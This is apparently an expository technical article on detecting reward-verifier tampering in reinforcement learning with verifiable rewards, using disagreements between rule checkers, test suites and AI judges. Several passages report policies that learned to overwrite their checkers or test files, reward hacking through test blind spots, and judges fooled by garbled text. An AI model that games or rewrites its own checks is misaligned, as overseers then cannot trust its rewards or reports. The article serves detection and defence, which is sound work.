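# Cross-checking reward verifiers: using disagreement between rule-based, execution-based and model-based checks to detect tampering

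## The three kinds of reward verifier and how they can be tampered with

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by using an automatic check, with no human grader, to decide whether each attempt at a task earns a reward. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming, where a stored answer or a set of tests can show whether an attempt succeeded. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR. The model being trained is called the policy. One complete attempt, including any tool use, is called a rollout, and the program or model that accepts or rejects it is called the verifier.

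A verifier is a proxy for what the developer wants. When it is wrong, training pushes the policy towards behaviour the developer doesn't want, and the developer may not notice because the recorded reward can keep rising. One safeguard is to score the same rollouts with a second verifier of a different kind and check where the two disagree. A disagreement can come from tampering or from an ordinary mistake, and telling which requires knowing how each verifier works and how the wrong reward came about.

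### From prompt to update

Suppose a mathematics prompt asks for the probability of drawing a red marble from a bag of 36 marbles, 12 of them red. The dataset stores the reference answer, 1/3, alongside the problem. The policy writes four independent rollouts, ending in 1/3, 12/36, 2/3 and 1/2. (Real groups are often larger. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the training algorithm described below, sampled 64 per question.) The verifier compares each final answer with the reference and returns 1 or 0.

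Since 12/36 equals 1/3, a checker that evaluates fractions returns 1, 1, 0, 0, while one that only compares strings returns 1, 0, 0, 0. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), an audit of answer checkers, cites this pair of fractions as a case where a checker marks a right answer wrong.

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) turns these verdicts into a training signal by comparing each rollout with the others for the same prompt. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

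$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct rollout gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The rollout ending in 1/3 then gets about +1.73, while the equally correct 12/36 gets −0.58, the same as the two wrong answers.

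The update gives every token (word fragment) in a rollout that rollout's advantage, then adjusts the policy's weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. *DeepSeekMath* also limits the size of each step and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. The policy then writes fresh rollouts and the cycle repeats. Over many rounds with the string-comparing checker, the policy would learn to reduce its fractions, which is fairly harmless, but it would learn this by being penalised for mathematically correct answers.

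Developers vary the formula. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model of that name, drops the division by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly every rollout got the same verdict. The drawback of dropping it is that hard questions with only a few correct rollouts count for less. In both versions, if all rollouts in a group get the same reward, their advantages are all zero, so a broken verifier that accepted everything would give the policy no training signal. A faulty verifier can steer the policy only if it accepts some rollouts in a group and rejects others. GRPO then amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes, as Gupta and Joshi note.

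One coding example is task 58 of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. The task is to write a function that returns the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) prints the full prompt and a correct program, which collects the matches in a set and then sorts them. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) show a ChatGPT program that sorts first and converts to a set at the end. This is a mistake because Python sets do not preserve order, though a handful of small numbers can come out sorted anyway. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reproduces two of the benchmark's tests, one expecting an empty list and one expecting [2, 3], and neither could catch the mistake. The ChatGPT program passes all the original tests but fails on an input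 that Liu and colleagues added, the list [6, 8, 1] paired with itself.

HumanEval is a benchmark for measuring models, but a training task has the same parts. Suppose a group contains the correct program, the wrong-order program and two programs that crash. The original tests return rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the wrong-order program gets the same advantage as the correct one, +1. Adding the extra input changes the rewards to 1, 0, 0 and 0, which lowers the wrong-order program's advantage to −0.58. The arithmetic is the same as in the marbles example, but the harm is different because the weak tests reward the policy for being wrong.

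### What each verifier reads and what it misses

A rule-based verifier reads little besides the final answer. Xin describes it as extracting a piece of text, normalising it and comparing it with the reference. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) gives a typical procedure. The verifier looks for an answer in the conventional box and, if it finds none, takes the last number in the text. It then tests for equality with SymPy, a Python algebra library, for up to five seconds, and compares strings if time runs out. Each step can fail even when the answer is correct. Xin found checkers that accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) specifies exact versions of SymPy and the parsing software it uses, and describes that configuration as crucial.

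A rule-based checker's verdict depends on the answer key and on a configuration that few people look at. The checker never examines the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. It also lacks context, so it may reject a correct answer written in a different form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples, 0.5π against 90° and "3 hours" against "180 minutes".

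An execution-based verifier runs the submitted program and examines the output. *AceReason-Nemotron* rewards a program only if it passes the full set of tests within the time limit; the *Olmo 3* team also tried rewarding programs by the percentage of tests passed. The verdict depends on the test files and on whatever produced the expected outputs. Liu and colleagues found errors even in HumanEval's reference solutions. The *Olmo 3* team took some test suites from outside datasets and generated others. It ran the generated tests against a generated solution, kept problems whose solution passed more than 80% of them, and discarded the tests that the solution failed. This filter removes bad tests, but it would also remove a good test that had caught a bug in the solution.

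Tests check a program's behaviour only on the inputs they cover. They also do not check how the program produces its output, so a program that looks up the expected values gets the same verdict as one that computes the answer.

A model-based verifier, or AI judge, reads text. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a simple one in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and replies YES or NO. The researchers withheld the policy's reasoning to avoid biasing the judge. *Olmo 3* used a larger model, Qwen3 32B, to score chat responses between 0 and 1, with a reference answer for only some prompts.

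The judge's verdict depends on its prompt, the reference if there is one, and the judge's own competence. The judge runs no code in either of these designs and works only from the text it is given. Some of that text comes from the policy, so the policy can influence the verdict by wording alone. Huang and colleagues fooled judges with empty characters and garbled text.

A training run can use several kinds of verifier without cross-checking them. *Olmo 3* describes a run that covered roughly 105,000 prompts and used all three kinds, but the team assigned each kind of task its own verifier. Mathematics rollouts were scored by the symbolic checker and never by the judge, so there was no second verdict to compare with the first.

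### Counting the errors

Suppose a verifier scores 100 rollouts, and someone then carefully checks which ones were correct. The counts below are invented.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct rollouts | 48 | 12 (false negatives) | 60 |
| Incorrect rollouts | 2 (false positives) | 38 | 40 |

A false positive is an incorrect rollout that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct one that it rejects. Precision, the share of accepted rollouts that are correct, is 96% here (48 of 50). Recall, the share of correct rollouts that the verifier accepts, is 80% (48 of 60). The false-positive rate is 5% (2 of the 40 incorrect rollouts), and the false-negative rate is 20% (12 of the 60 correct ones).

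Precision depends on the policy as well as on the verifier. If a weaker policy got only 6 rollouts in 100 right, a verifier with the same two error rates would accept about five correct rollouts and about five wrong ones, so precision would drop to roughly a half.

Gupta and Joshi combine the two error rates into J, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. In the table, a correct rollout receives an average reward of 0.80 and an incorrect one 0.05. GRPO learns from reward differences within a group, so the relevant quantity is the gap between these averages, 0.75, which equals J. If errors are random, the learning signal is multiplied by J (dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor). At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information about correctness, and below zero they push the policy away from correct answers.

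Random errors are easier to handle than systematic ones, which depend on some property of the rollout, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to produce or avoid that property. The marble checker's mistake is systematic because it recurs whenever the policy leaves that fraction unreduced. Systematic false positives are the dangerous kind, and Gupta and Joshi call them exploitable when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

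Answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, tests mostly err by passing wrong programs, and judges lean towards accepting. But Gupta and Joshi note that the direction of error depends more on what the verifier checks and who built it than on which kind it is. Xin found a rule-based checker that is too lenient, with a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000 that lets it accept 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. In one audit that the survey covers, tests written by a language model were too strict and frequently rejected the reference solution itself.

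### Where a wrong reward comes from

Gupta and Joshi identify four points at which errors enter the training loop:

1. The reference. The answer key is wrong, or it lists one acceptable answer where several exist.
2. Extraction and configuration. The software picks out the wrong piece of text, or its settings cause it to misread the right one.
3. The checker itself. The comparison rule is too loose, the test suite is thin, or the judge falls for a phrase.
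4. Access. The policy can alter the verifier or the environment in which it runs.

These points show where a fault is, but not who caused it. A wrong answer key looks the same whether an annotator made a mistake or a supplier altered it. Tampering means any change to the verifier, its tests or its reference answers that makes it reward the wrong thing. Either a supplier or the policy can make the change. The wrong-order program from HumanEval could earn its reward in three ways, two of which involve tampering.

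A supplier can tamper with a verifier by delivering a test file with altered expected outputs. Developers who import problems and tests from outside, as the *Olmo 3* team did, depend on their suppliers not to do this, though importing them is ordinary practice and no sign of foul play. The dependence is greater when an outside company computes the reward. *VRMaaS* (2026) considers a provider that returns incorrect rewards, substitutes a cheaper or outdated model, or changes its numerical settings. It proposes a cryptographic proof that the reported reward came from the agreed computation. The proof doesn't show that the agreed computation was sound, so a flawed test suite would still pass. The supplier can also be the customer. In *Bait* (2026), users of a training service bring a reward function that favours harmful responses, on purpose or by accident. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), Guo,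 Shi and colleagues showed experimentally that an attacker can poison RLVR training without modifying the verifier. Evidence about corrupt suppliers consists largely of threat models and staged attacks like these, and there is far less of it than there is about policies that game their verifiers.

A policy can also tamper with an execution-based verifier by changing a test file that was originally intact. For example, a coding agent with write access to its own tests could replace a failing assertion. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes tampering with the reward function as rewriting its source code, which is close to what such an agent would be doing. Gupta and Joshi list two studies in which the policy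 could overwrite its checker, and in both, at least one model learned to do so.

A wrong program can also pass when nobody has changed anything, because the tests lack an input like [6, 8, 1]. This is reward hacking through a blind spot, which *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) defines as optimising for the verifier's acceptance criteria instead of the intended task. It requires no intent. The error in ChatGPT's program was presumably an ordinary bug, and a policy in training could produce the same bug by accident. The reward would then make the bug more frequent.

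These cases differ in what an investigator could find afterwards. Comparing the test files before and after a run would expose a policy that edited them. It would miss corruption by a supplier, because the files were already wrong when they arrived. Detecting that requires a trusted original or an independent solution to the problem. If the verifier has a blind spot, every file is as its author intended, and an investigator can find the fault only by checking the rollout against something the first verifier did not check.

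## What a disagreement between verifiers can and cannot show

A verifier's own verdicts cannot expose its blind spots. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a training run with a single verifier. Its proofs also help show what a second verifier would have to add.

### What one verifier's record leaves open

Moya and colleagues call every false positive a hack. The proofs address whether someone with the whole training record could tell a run with hacks from a run without any. The record consists of every prompt, rollout and verdict, plus the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients at each step. It includes this much so that poor logging can't explain the result.

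By Proposition 4.1, the training record cannot be used to detect whether accepted rollouts are hacks. Suppose two runs share the same verifier, prompts, starting policy and random seeds, but every accepted rollout is correct in one run and some are hacks in the other. Both runs begin with identical records, so they draw the same prompt and the policy writes the same rollout. The verdict depends only on the prompt and the rollout, so the verdict and the resulting update are also the same. The records stay identical at every later step because correctness affects neither the verdict nor the update. An alarm computed from the record must therefore go off in both runs or in neither. Since this holds for every choice of seeds, the alarm's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

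Proposition 4.2 concerns identifying which rollouts are hacks, given that some are. In the HumanEval example, someone who saw only the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 could label the correct program a hack and the wrong-order program correct, or the reverse. Moya and colleagues swap these labels for all accepted rollouts at once. Any guess about a given rollout is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so its error probability is at least one half under at least one of them.

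Proposition 4.3 concerns repairing the training with a controller that uses only the record to adjust each update, aiming to make hacks rarer without making correct rollouts rarer. Under the swapped labels, an update that reduces hacks becomes one that reduces correct rollouts. Nothing in the record favours either labelling, so no controller can guarantee success under both. A penalty on drift from a reference copy of the model has the same limit, because it restricts how far the policy moves but not whether it moves towards correct answers.

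The proofs assume that the verifier and prompts are fixed, that the verifier never rejects a correct rollout, and that the verdicts are the only information about correctness. The assumption of no false negatives looks unrealistic after the 12/36 example, but dropping it doesn't solve the monitor's problem. Moya and colleagues point out that this only adds more labellings that fit the record, and the indistinguishable ones remain. An answer key that a supplier altered before training began is a fixed verifier, so the result covers it. If a policy rewrites its tests halfway through a run, the verifier changes and the result doesn't apply.

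The proof depends mainly on its ban on outside information. The record includes the text of every rollout, and a programmer who read the wrong-order program might well spot the mistake, but the proof counts that programmer's knowledge of what the task requires as outside information. Without any such knowledge, the result is close to a truism. Moya and colleagues accept that a monitor may do well on a particular task, and rule out only a guarantee that holds for every labelling the verdicts allow. This still means that neither more logging nor a cleverer statistic on the reward curve could certify a run as clean.

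Their experiments show how uninformative the curve can be. In a simulated one-step learning problem, the verifier's reward rose in every run. When hacks made up 10% of accepted responses at the start, correctness rose as well. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. They also trained the small language model Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. They planted this flaw themselves, and they know the share of correct answers only because they checked all the digits.

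Detection therefore needs information from outside the verifier that sets the reward. Moya and colleagues get it from audits, which show whether selected rollouts are really correct. Using a second verifier takes less work but is less reliable. Running it isn't enough, because its verdicts also depend only on the prompt and the rollout, and the label swap still works when the record includes both verifiers' verdicts. The investigator also has to know, or assume, something about how often the second verifier is right.

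### Pass-side and fail-side disagreements

Suppose verifier 1 sets the reward and verifier 2 checks the same rollouts without affecting it. A pass-side disagreement is a rollout that verifier 1 accepts and verifier 2 rejects. A fail-side disagreement is the reverse. Let s be the share of rollouts that are correct, a₁ and a₂ the verifiers' false-positive rates, and b₁ and b₂ their false-negative rates. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that once we know whether a rollout is correct, knowing one verdict does not help predict the other.

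A correct rollout ends up on the pass side if verifier 1 rightly accepts it, with probability 1 − b₁, and verifier 2 wrongly rejects it, with probability b₂. A wrong rollout ends up there if verifier 1 wrongly accepts it and verifier 2 rightly rejects it. Hence

$$P(\text{pass-side}) = s(1-b_1)b_2 + (1-s)a_1(1-a_2)$$

and, by the same reasoning with the verdicts exchanged,

$$P(\text{fail-side}) = s\,b_1(1-b_2) + (1-s)(1-a_1)a_2$$

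In the pass-side formula, the first term counts false alarms and the second counts wrong rollouts that earned a reward, which are what the investigator is looking for. The fail-side terms include no such rollouts, because they cover only rollouts that verifier 1 rejected.

In this example with invented counts, 5,000 of 10,000 rollouts are correct, 4,900 are wrong without tampering, and 100 are wrong but earn a reward through tampering. A rule checker sets the reward. It rejects 14% of the correct answers, which is the worse end of the average range that Gupta and Joshi give for such checkers on mathematics. The only wrong answers it passes are the tampered ones. A judge, which gives the second verdict, errs on 5% of the untampered rollouts, whether correct or wrong, and catches 90% of the tampered ones.

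| | Both accept | Pass-side | Fail-side | Both reject | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 4,085 | 215 | 665 | 35 | 5,000 |
| Honestly wrong | 0 | 0 | 245 | 4,655 | 4,900 |
| Tampered | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 4,095 | 305 | 910 | 4,690 | 10,000 |

The verifiers disagree on 1,215 rollouts, of which 90 (7.4%) involve tampering. More than half of the disagreements are correct answers that the rule checker rejected and the judge accepted. All 90 tampered rollouts are among the 305 that the rule checker accepted and the judge rejected, so an investigator can find them by reading only those cases, about a quarter of the disagreements. Tampering makes up 29.5% of this smaller set. Another 10 tampered rollouts are among the 4,095 that both verifiers accept, so examining disagreements cannot find them.

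The example slightly violates the independence assumption, because the judge accepts 10% of tampered rollouts but only 5% of honestly wrong ones. Using the judge's average false-positive rate of 5.1%, the formula predicts 95 tampered rollouts on the pass side, while the true count is 90. If the judge accepted half of the tampered rollouts, the formula would still predict 94, but the true count would be 50. A judge's average error rate poorly predicts its performance on rollouts that have already fooled another verifier.

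The base rate of tampering matters more than either of these. The next table keeps the 5,000 correct rollouts and both verifiers' behavior fixed, and changes only how many of the wrong rollouts involve tampering.

| Tampered rollouts per 10,000 | Pass-side disagreements | Tampered share of pass-side | Tampered share of all disagreements |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 215 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 224 | 4.0% | 0.8% |
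| 100 | 305 | 29.5% | 7.4% |
| 500 | 665 | 67.7% | 28.9% |
| 1,000 | 1,115 | 80.7% | 45.5% |

The 215 false alarms persist because they come from the judge rejecting correct work. A pass-side disagreement is more likely than not to come from tampering only once about 240 of the 10,000 rollouts have been tampered with. Early in a run, when catching a hack would be most useful, nearly every alarm is false.

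A 5% error rate on honest rollouts is also low for a judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. If the judge in the example had those error rates, and accepted tampered rollouts as often as other wrong answers, the pass side would grow to 763 cases, and only 66 of them (8.7%) would involve tampering.

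A single disagreement is weak evidence, but the total can be stronger evidence. If the judge's errors were independent from one rollout to the next, the count of 215 expected without tampering would have a standard deviation of about 15, so a count of 305 would stand out clearly but 224 would not. Real errors cluster, since rollouts for the same prompt share its difficulties. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between the failures of one rule checker across the eight rollouts of a group. If the judge's errors clustered that strongly, the standard deviation would roughly double, and 305 would still be unusual. To make this comparison, the investigator must know the error rates that give the expected count of 215.

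### Estimating error rates without labels

The direct way to measure error rates is to have people label a sample of rollouts. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate error rates without labels when several observers classify the same cases, and Hui and Walter (1980) did the same for medical tests when there is no perfect test to compare them against. Both methods rely on the fact that accurate verifiers agree more often than they would by chance.

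Two verifiers don't supply enough data to determine the five unknowns s, a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂. Each rollout falls into one of four combinations of verdicts, and the four frequencies add up to 1, so the data supply only three independent numbers. In the worked example, an investigator without labels sees only the bottom row of the first table (4,095, 305, 910 and 4,690). Those counts also fit a batch with no tampering, in which half the rollouts are correct, the rule checker rejects 12% of the correct ones and never passes a wrong one, and the judge rejects 6.9% of correct rollouts and accepts 7.0% of wrong ones. The investigator therefore can't tell from the counts alone whether tampering occurred.

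A third verifier brings the numbers level. Eight combinations give seven independent frequencies, and there are now seven unknowns. Equal counts don't guarantee a solution, but Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give one for three judges with independent errors. It uses J, introduced earlier as 1 minus the two error rates. Let c₁₂ be the covariance of verifiers 1 and 2, which is how much more often they accept together than their separate acceptance rates would predict, and let T be the corresponding three-way quantity (the third central moment). Then

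$$c_{12} = s(1-s)J_1J_2, \qquad T = s(1-s)(1-2s)J_1J_2J_3$$

with matching equations for c₁₃ and c₂₃. Dividing the square of T by the product of the covariances cancels every J:

$$\frac{T^2}{c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}} = \frac{(1-2s)^2}{s(1-s)}$$

Suppose c₁₂ is 0.12, the other two covariances are 0.075, and T is 0.03. The ratio is 1.33, so s is either 0.25 or 0.75. If every J is positive, a positive T means that fewer than half of the rollouts are correct, so s is 0.25. Since c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃ equals s(1 − s)J₁², J₁ is 0.8. If verifier 1 accepts 30% of rollouts, its false-positive rate is 0.30 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.10 and its false-negative rate is also 0.10, both calculated without labelled rollouts.

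The requirement that J be positive is an assumption. If we swap the labels "correct" and "incorrect" and reverse the sign of every J, all the frequencies stay the same, so the data cannot distinguish three good verifiers from three that are reliably wrong. Ameur and colleagues assume that every J is positive, meaning that each verifier does better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the Dawid–Skene method to AI judges, picks the solution that agrees better with the majority vote. That is sensible as long as the majority is usually right. If two of three verifiers share a fault that affects a whole batch, the majority vote has the fault too, and the method will mark the sound verifier as the broken one.

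Hui and Walter's method needs only two verifiers because it splits the cases into groups. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the conditions: the groups must differ in how common the disease is, each test must have the same error rates in every group, and the tests' errors must be independent given the animal's true state. Each group adds three frequencies and only one new unknown, its prevalence. Two groups therefore give six frequencies for six unknowns. The study of coronavirus tests in *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* used three groups, which gave nine frequencies for seven unknowns.

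For rollouts, the obvious groups are easy and hard prompts, or early and late stages of training. Correct answers are more common in one group than in the other, as the method requires. But the method also requires each verifier to have the same error rates in both groups, and these can differ widely. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier with no reference answer that rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% to the hardest. The share of wrong responses it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. Error rates can also vary with the length of the attempt. Ameur and colleagues quote an earlier analysis, which they did not rerun, of three judges grading web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest attempts and 18% to 48% among the longest.

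*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tested the Hui–Walter method on ordinary machine-learning classifiers, with mixed results. It applied the method to two public datasets and compared the estimates with the true labels. On breast-cancer records, the intervals for the error rates contained the true values, but the intervals for the share of positive cases did not in either group. On income data, the estimated shares of positive cases were right or very close, but none of the intervals for the error rates contained the true value.

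Rare errors are also hard to measure, and tampering may be rare. For a planned trial of a cattle tuberculosis test, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* calculated that 50,000 samples would be enough to estimate a false-positive rate of 0.1% only to within about 0.4 percentage points. That precision would be enough to detect 100 tampered rollouts among the 5,000 wrong ones in the worked example (a false-positive rate of 2%), but not ten (0.2%).

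Independence is the condition most likely to fail. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) shows why this matters with a simple example. Suppose a set of imperfect labels is right 90% of the time, and a classifier agrees with those labels 90% of the time. At that agreement rate, the classifier could be right on every item, if it departs from the labels exactly where they are wrong, or on only 80%, if it repeats all their mistakes and adds as many of its own.

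Dependent errors are a particular concern with AI judges. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption because language models share training text, benchmarks and synthetic data. It concludes that the error rates can then only be bounded, with the help of outside calibration. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), discussed in a later section, measures how far such errors correlate. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the label-free estimate of an agent's success rate grew from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' errors became more dependent. A 3.4-point error would obscure the tampering in the worked example, which affected only 1% of rollouts. In the same simulations, human labels on a random tenth of the cases kept the error below one point throughout.

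In practice, a small number of labels can help a lot. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran the Dawid–Skene method with only two AI classifiers, one fewer than the minimum given above, and anchored it with 400 human annotations. Labelling a few hundred rollouts is probably a better use of effort for a developer with two verifiers than building a more elaborate model of unlabelled ones.

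### When both verifiers read the same answer key

The errors of a rule checker and a judge are not independent if both use the same corrupted reference, even though the two work by very different mechanisms. Suppose a supplier delivers the marbles problem with 2/3 as the reference answer instead of 1/3. The symbolic checker accepts the rollout ending in 2/3 and rejects the other three, which end in 1/3, 12/36 and 1/2. A judge that compares answers with the stored reference does the same. Both reject the two correct rollouts and accept one of the two wrong ones. If the errors were independent at those rates, the formulas would predict an average of one disagreement per four rollouts, but here there are none. The cross-check therefore flags nothing, and training continues with an advantage of +1.73 for 2/3 and −0.58 for every other answer, including the correct ones.

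Verifiers that share an answer key may not be independent, however differently they process it, so a statistical model of their results needs to allow for dependence between them. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* covers four tests for a bacterial infection in sheep and goats, two of which detect antibodies. Because those two measure the same biological process, the researchers did not assume they were independent and added terms to the model to allow for dependence.

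In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) come close to answering whether a judge follows a false reference. They took four sets of factual questions, replaced the reference answers with wrong ones, and had 13 language models grade answers against them. They kept only replacements that conflicted with the judge's own beliefs. Some were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, and others were plausible mistakes.

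GPT-5 accepted answers that matched the false reference in 98.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the kind of replacement. It rejected correct answers at least 91.8% of the time when the reference was false. GPT-4o, an older model, followed false references much less often, accepting 14.0% to 43.3% of answers that matched a random replacement and 60.5% to 79.9% of those that matched a plausible one. Models that reason before answering tended to follow the reference more closely. On science questions with random replacements, Qwen-3-30B accepted 14.7% of matching answers, while its reasoning version accepted 94.4%.

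Lee and colleagues count it as a failure when a judge overrides the reference answer, which is reasonable if the reference is meant to be final. But overriding is useful for detecting a corrupted reference, and the stronger judges in the study mostly don't do it. The figures for GPT-4o also suggest that an attacker would benefit from choosing believable wrong answers. A malicious supplier could replace references, but the study covers short factual questions and involves no training. Judges may rely on the reference even more when they cannot solve the problem themselves, since Lee and colleagues found that they followed false references more readily on facts that change quickly, where their own knowledge was presumably weaker.

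A judge needs different information as well as a different mechanism. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that were incorrect according to a dataset's references but correct according to human annotators. These answers received average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 from judges that saw only the references, and 0.65 to 0.78 from judges given independently retrieved facts. For mathematics, the equivalent is a judge that solves the problem without seeing the answer key. On the marbles problem, a competent judge of this kind would reject 2/3 and accept both 1/3 and 12/36, producing one disagreement on the pass side and two on the fail side. The advice to read only the pass side therefore doesn't apply to an altered answer key, which also withholds reward from correct rollouts.

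A model-based judge raises more false alarms when it can't see the answer key. The reference-free verifier that Gupta and Joshi describe missed nearly half of the correct responses to the hardest problems. At that rate, the 215 false alarms in the worked example would become about 2,100. Unintentional mistakes in answer keys add more false alarms. The same survey reports wrong reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval, and annotation errors in 62% of sampled tasks that ask a model to turn questions into database queries.

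Grouping the disagreements by prompt should help a little in telling a wrong reference answer from a reward hack. A wrong reference answer affects every rollout for its own prompt and none for the others, whereas a hack the policy has learned is likely to appear across many prompts. Grouping can't show whether a wrong reference answer is sabotage or an honest mistake.

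## Mathematics: symbolic answer checkers paired with model verifiers

In mathematics, many disagreements between a rule-based checker and an AI judge start with a correct answer in an unexpected form. Huang and colleagues give an example from trigonometry. The problem asks for β, given that α and β are acute angles with sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10. The reference answer is π/4, and the policy answered 45°, which is the same angle. A rule checker rejected the answer, presumably because it had no rule for converting degrees to radians. A small DeepSeek model compared the same two expressions, did the conversion and accepted the answer. Both verifiers worked as designed, and the disagreement involved no tampering.

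An investigator has to find tampering among many disagreements like this one. How hard that is depends on how often rule checkers reject correct answers and on which rollouts the second verifier checks.

### How often rule checkers reject correct answers

To measure this, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets and collected 8,000 model responses. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing it with the reference answer. To check these labels, two people labelled 1,000 responses, some from a fifth dataset of science questions. Their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

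They then ran three common rule checkers on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open reasoning model. The checker in the VERL training software mainly matches strings. The Qwen-Math and Hugging Face checkers also parse LaTeX, the notation in which models write formulas. The table shows the share of correct responses each checker accepted, with a simple average in the last column.

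| Rule checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

Precision was about 99% or higher in every case. The paper's headline average recall of 86% and the low of 78% on Skywork-OR1 both match only the VERL row. The other two checkers would reject 7% or 8% of correct answers on average. All three had much lower recall on the science questions, from 35% to 58%.

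The precision figure is no evidence that the answer keys are sound, since GPT-4o judged each response against the same reference.

Recall was also lower for stronger models. The Hugging Face checker accepted 92% of correct responses from two DeepSeek models that write long chains of reasoning, and a larger share from weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that only the stronger models solve the complex problems, whose answers rules often misjudge. They compared different models rather than one policy at different stages of training, but if the pattern carries over, fail-side disagreements will become more common during a healthy run, so a rising count is weak evidence of tampering.

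Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a figure in *TinyV* that sounds much worse, finding that 38.5% of the rejections they audited were correct answers. They generated four responses to each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified and kept the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but failed Prime Verifier, another common rule-based checker. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then rechecked these responses, and a rejection counted as false only if both models accepted the response. This gave 87,000 false rejections. Xu and colleagues read 200 of them by hand and found one that the models had wrongly accepted. The most common cause of false rejections was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

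The 38.5% is the share of rejected responses that were correct. Unlike a false-negative rate, it also depends on how many answers were wrong. In the previous section's worked example, a checker that rejected 14% of correct answers made 5,600 rejections, of which 700 (12.5%) were false. If the policy improved until 9,000 of the 10,000 rollouts were correct, the same checker would make 1,260 false rejections and 1,000 justified ones, so 56% of its rejections would be false.

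Xu and colleagues also measured false negatives during GRPO training, using 5,000 hard problems and two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters. On average, about 20% of rollouts were false negatives. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked every rollout wrong for 50% of the prompts, while the two language models did so for only 35%. In the 15% of prompts that make up the difference, the policy had produced at least one correct answer but every rollout scored zero, so the policy learned nothing from them.

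### How much depends on the checker's settings

Xin's audit isolates the part of the problem that comes from formatting. Instead of collecting responses, Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their mathematical value. Any rejection is then an error by construction, and nobody has to judge whether the two forms are equivalent. Xin ran four checkers, scored each only on the answer forms it claims to handle, and found a wide spread in the share of rewrites accepted:

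| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted |
|---|---:|
| Math-Verify (the Hugging Face checker), plain expressions only | 53.8% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% |
| String, then numeric, then symbolic comparison with SymPy | 87.3% |
| String normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line of work | 95.2% |

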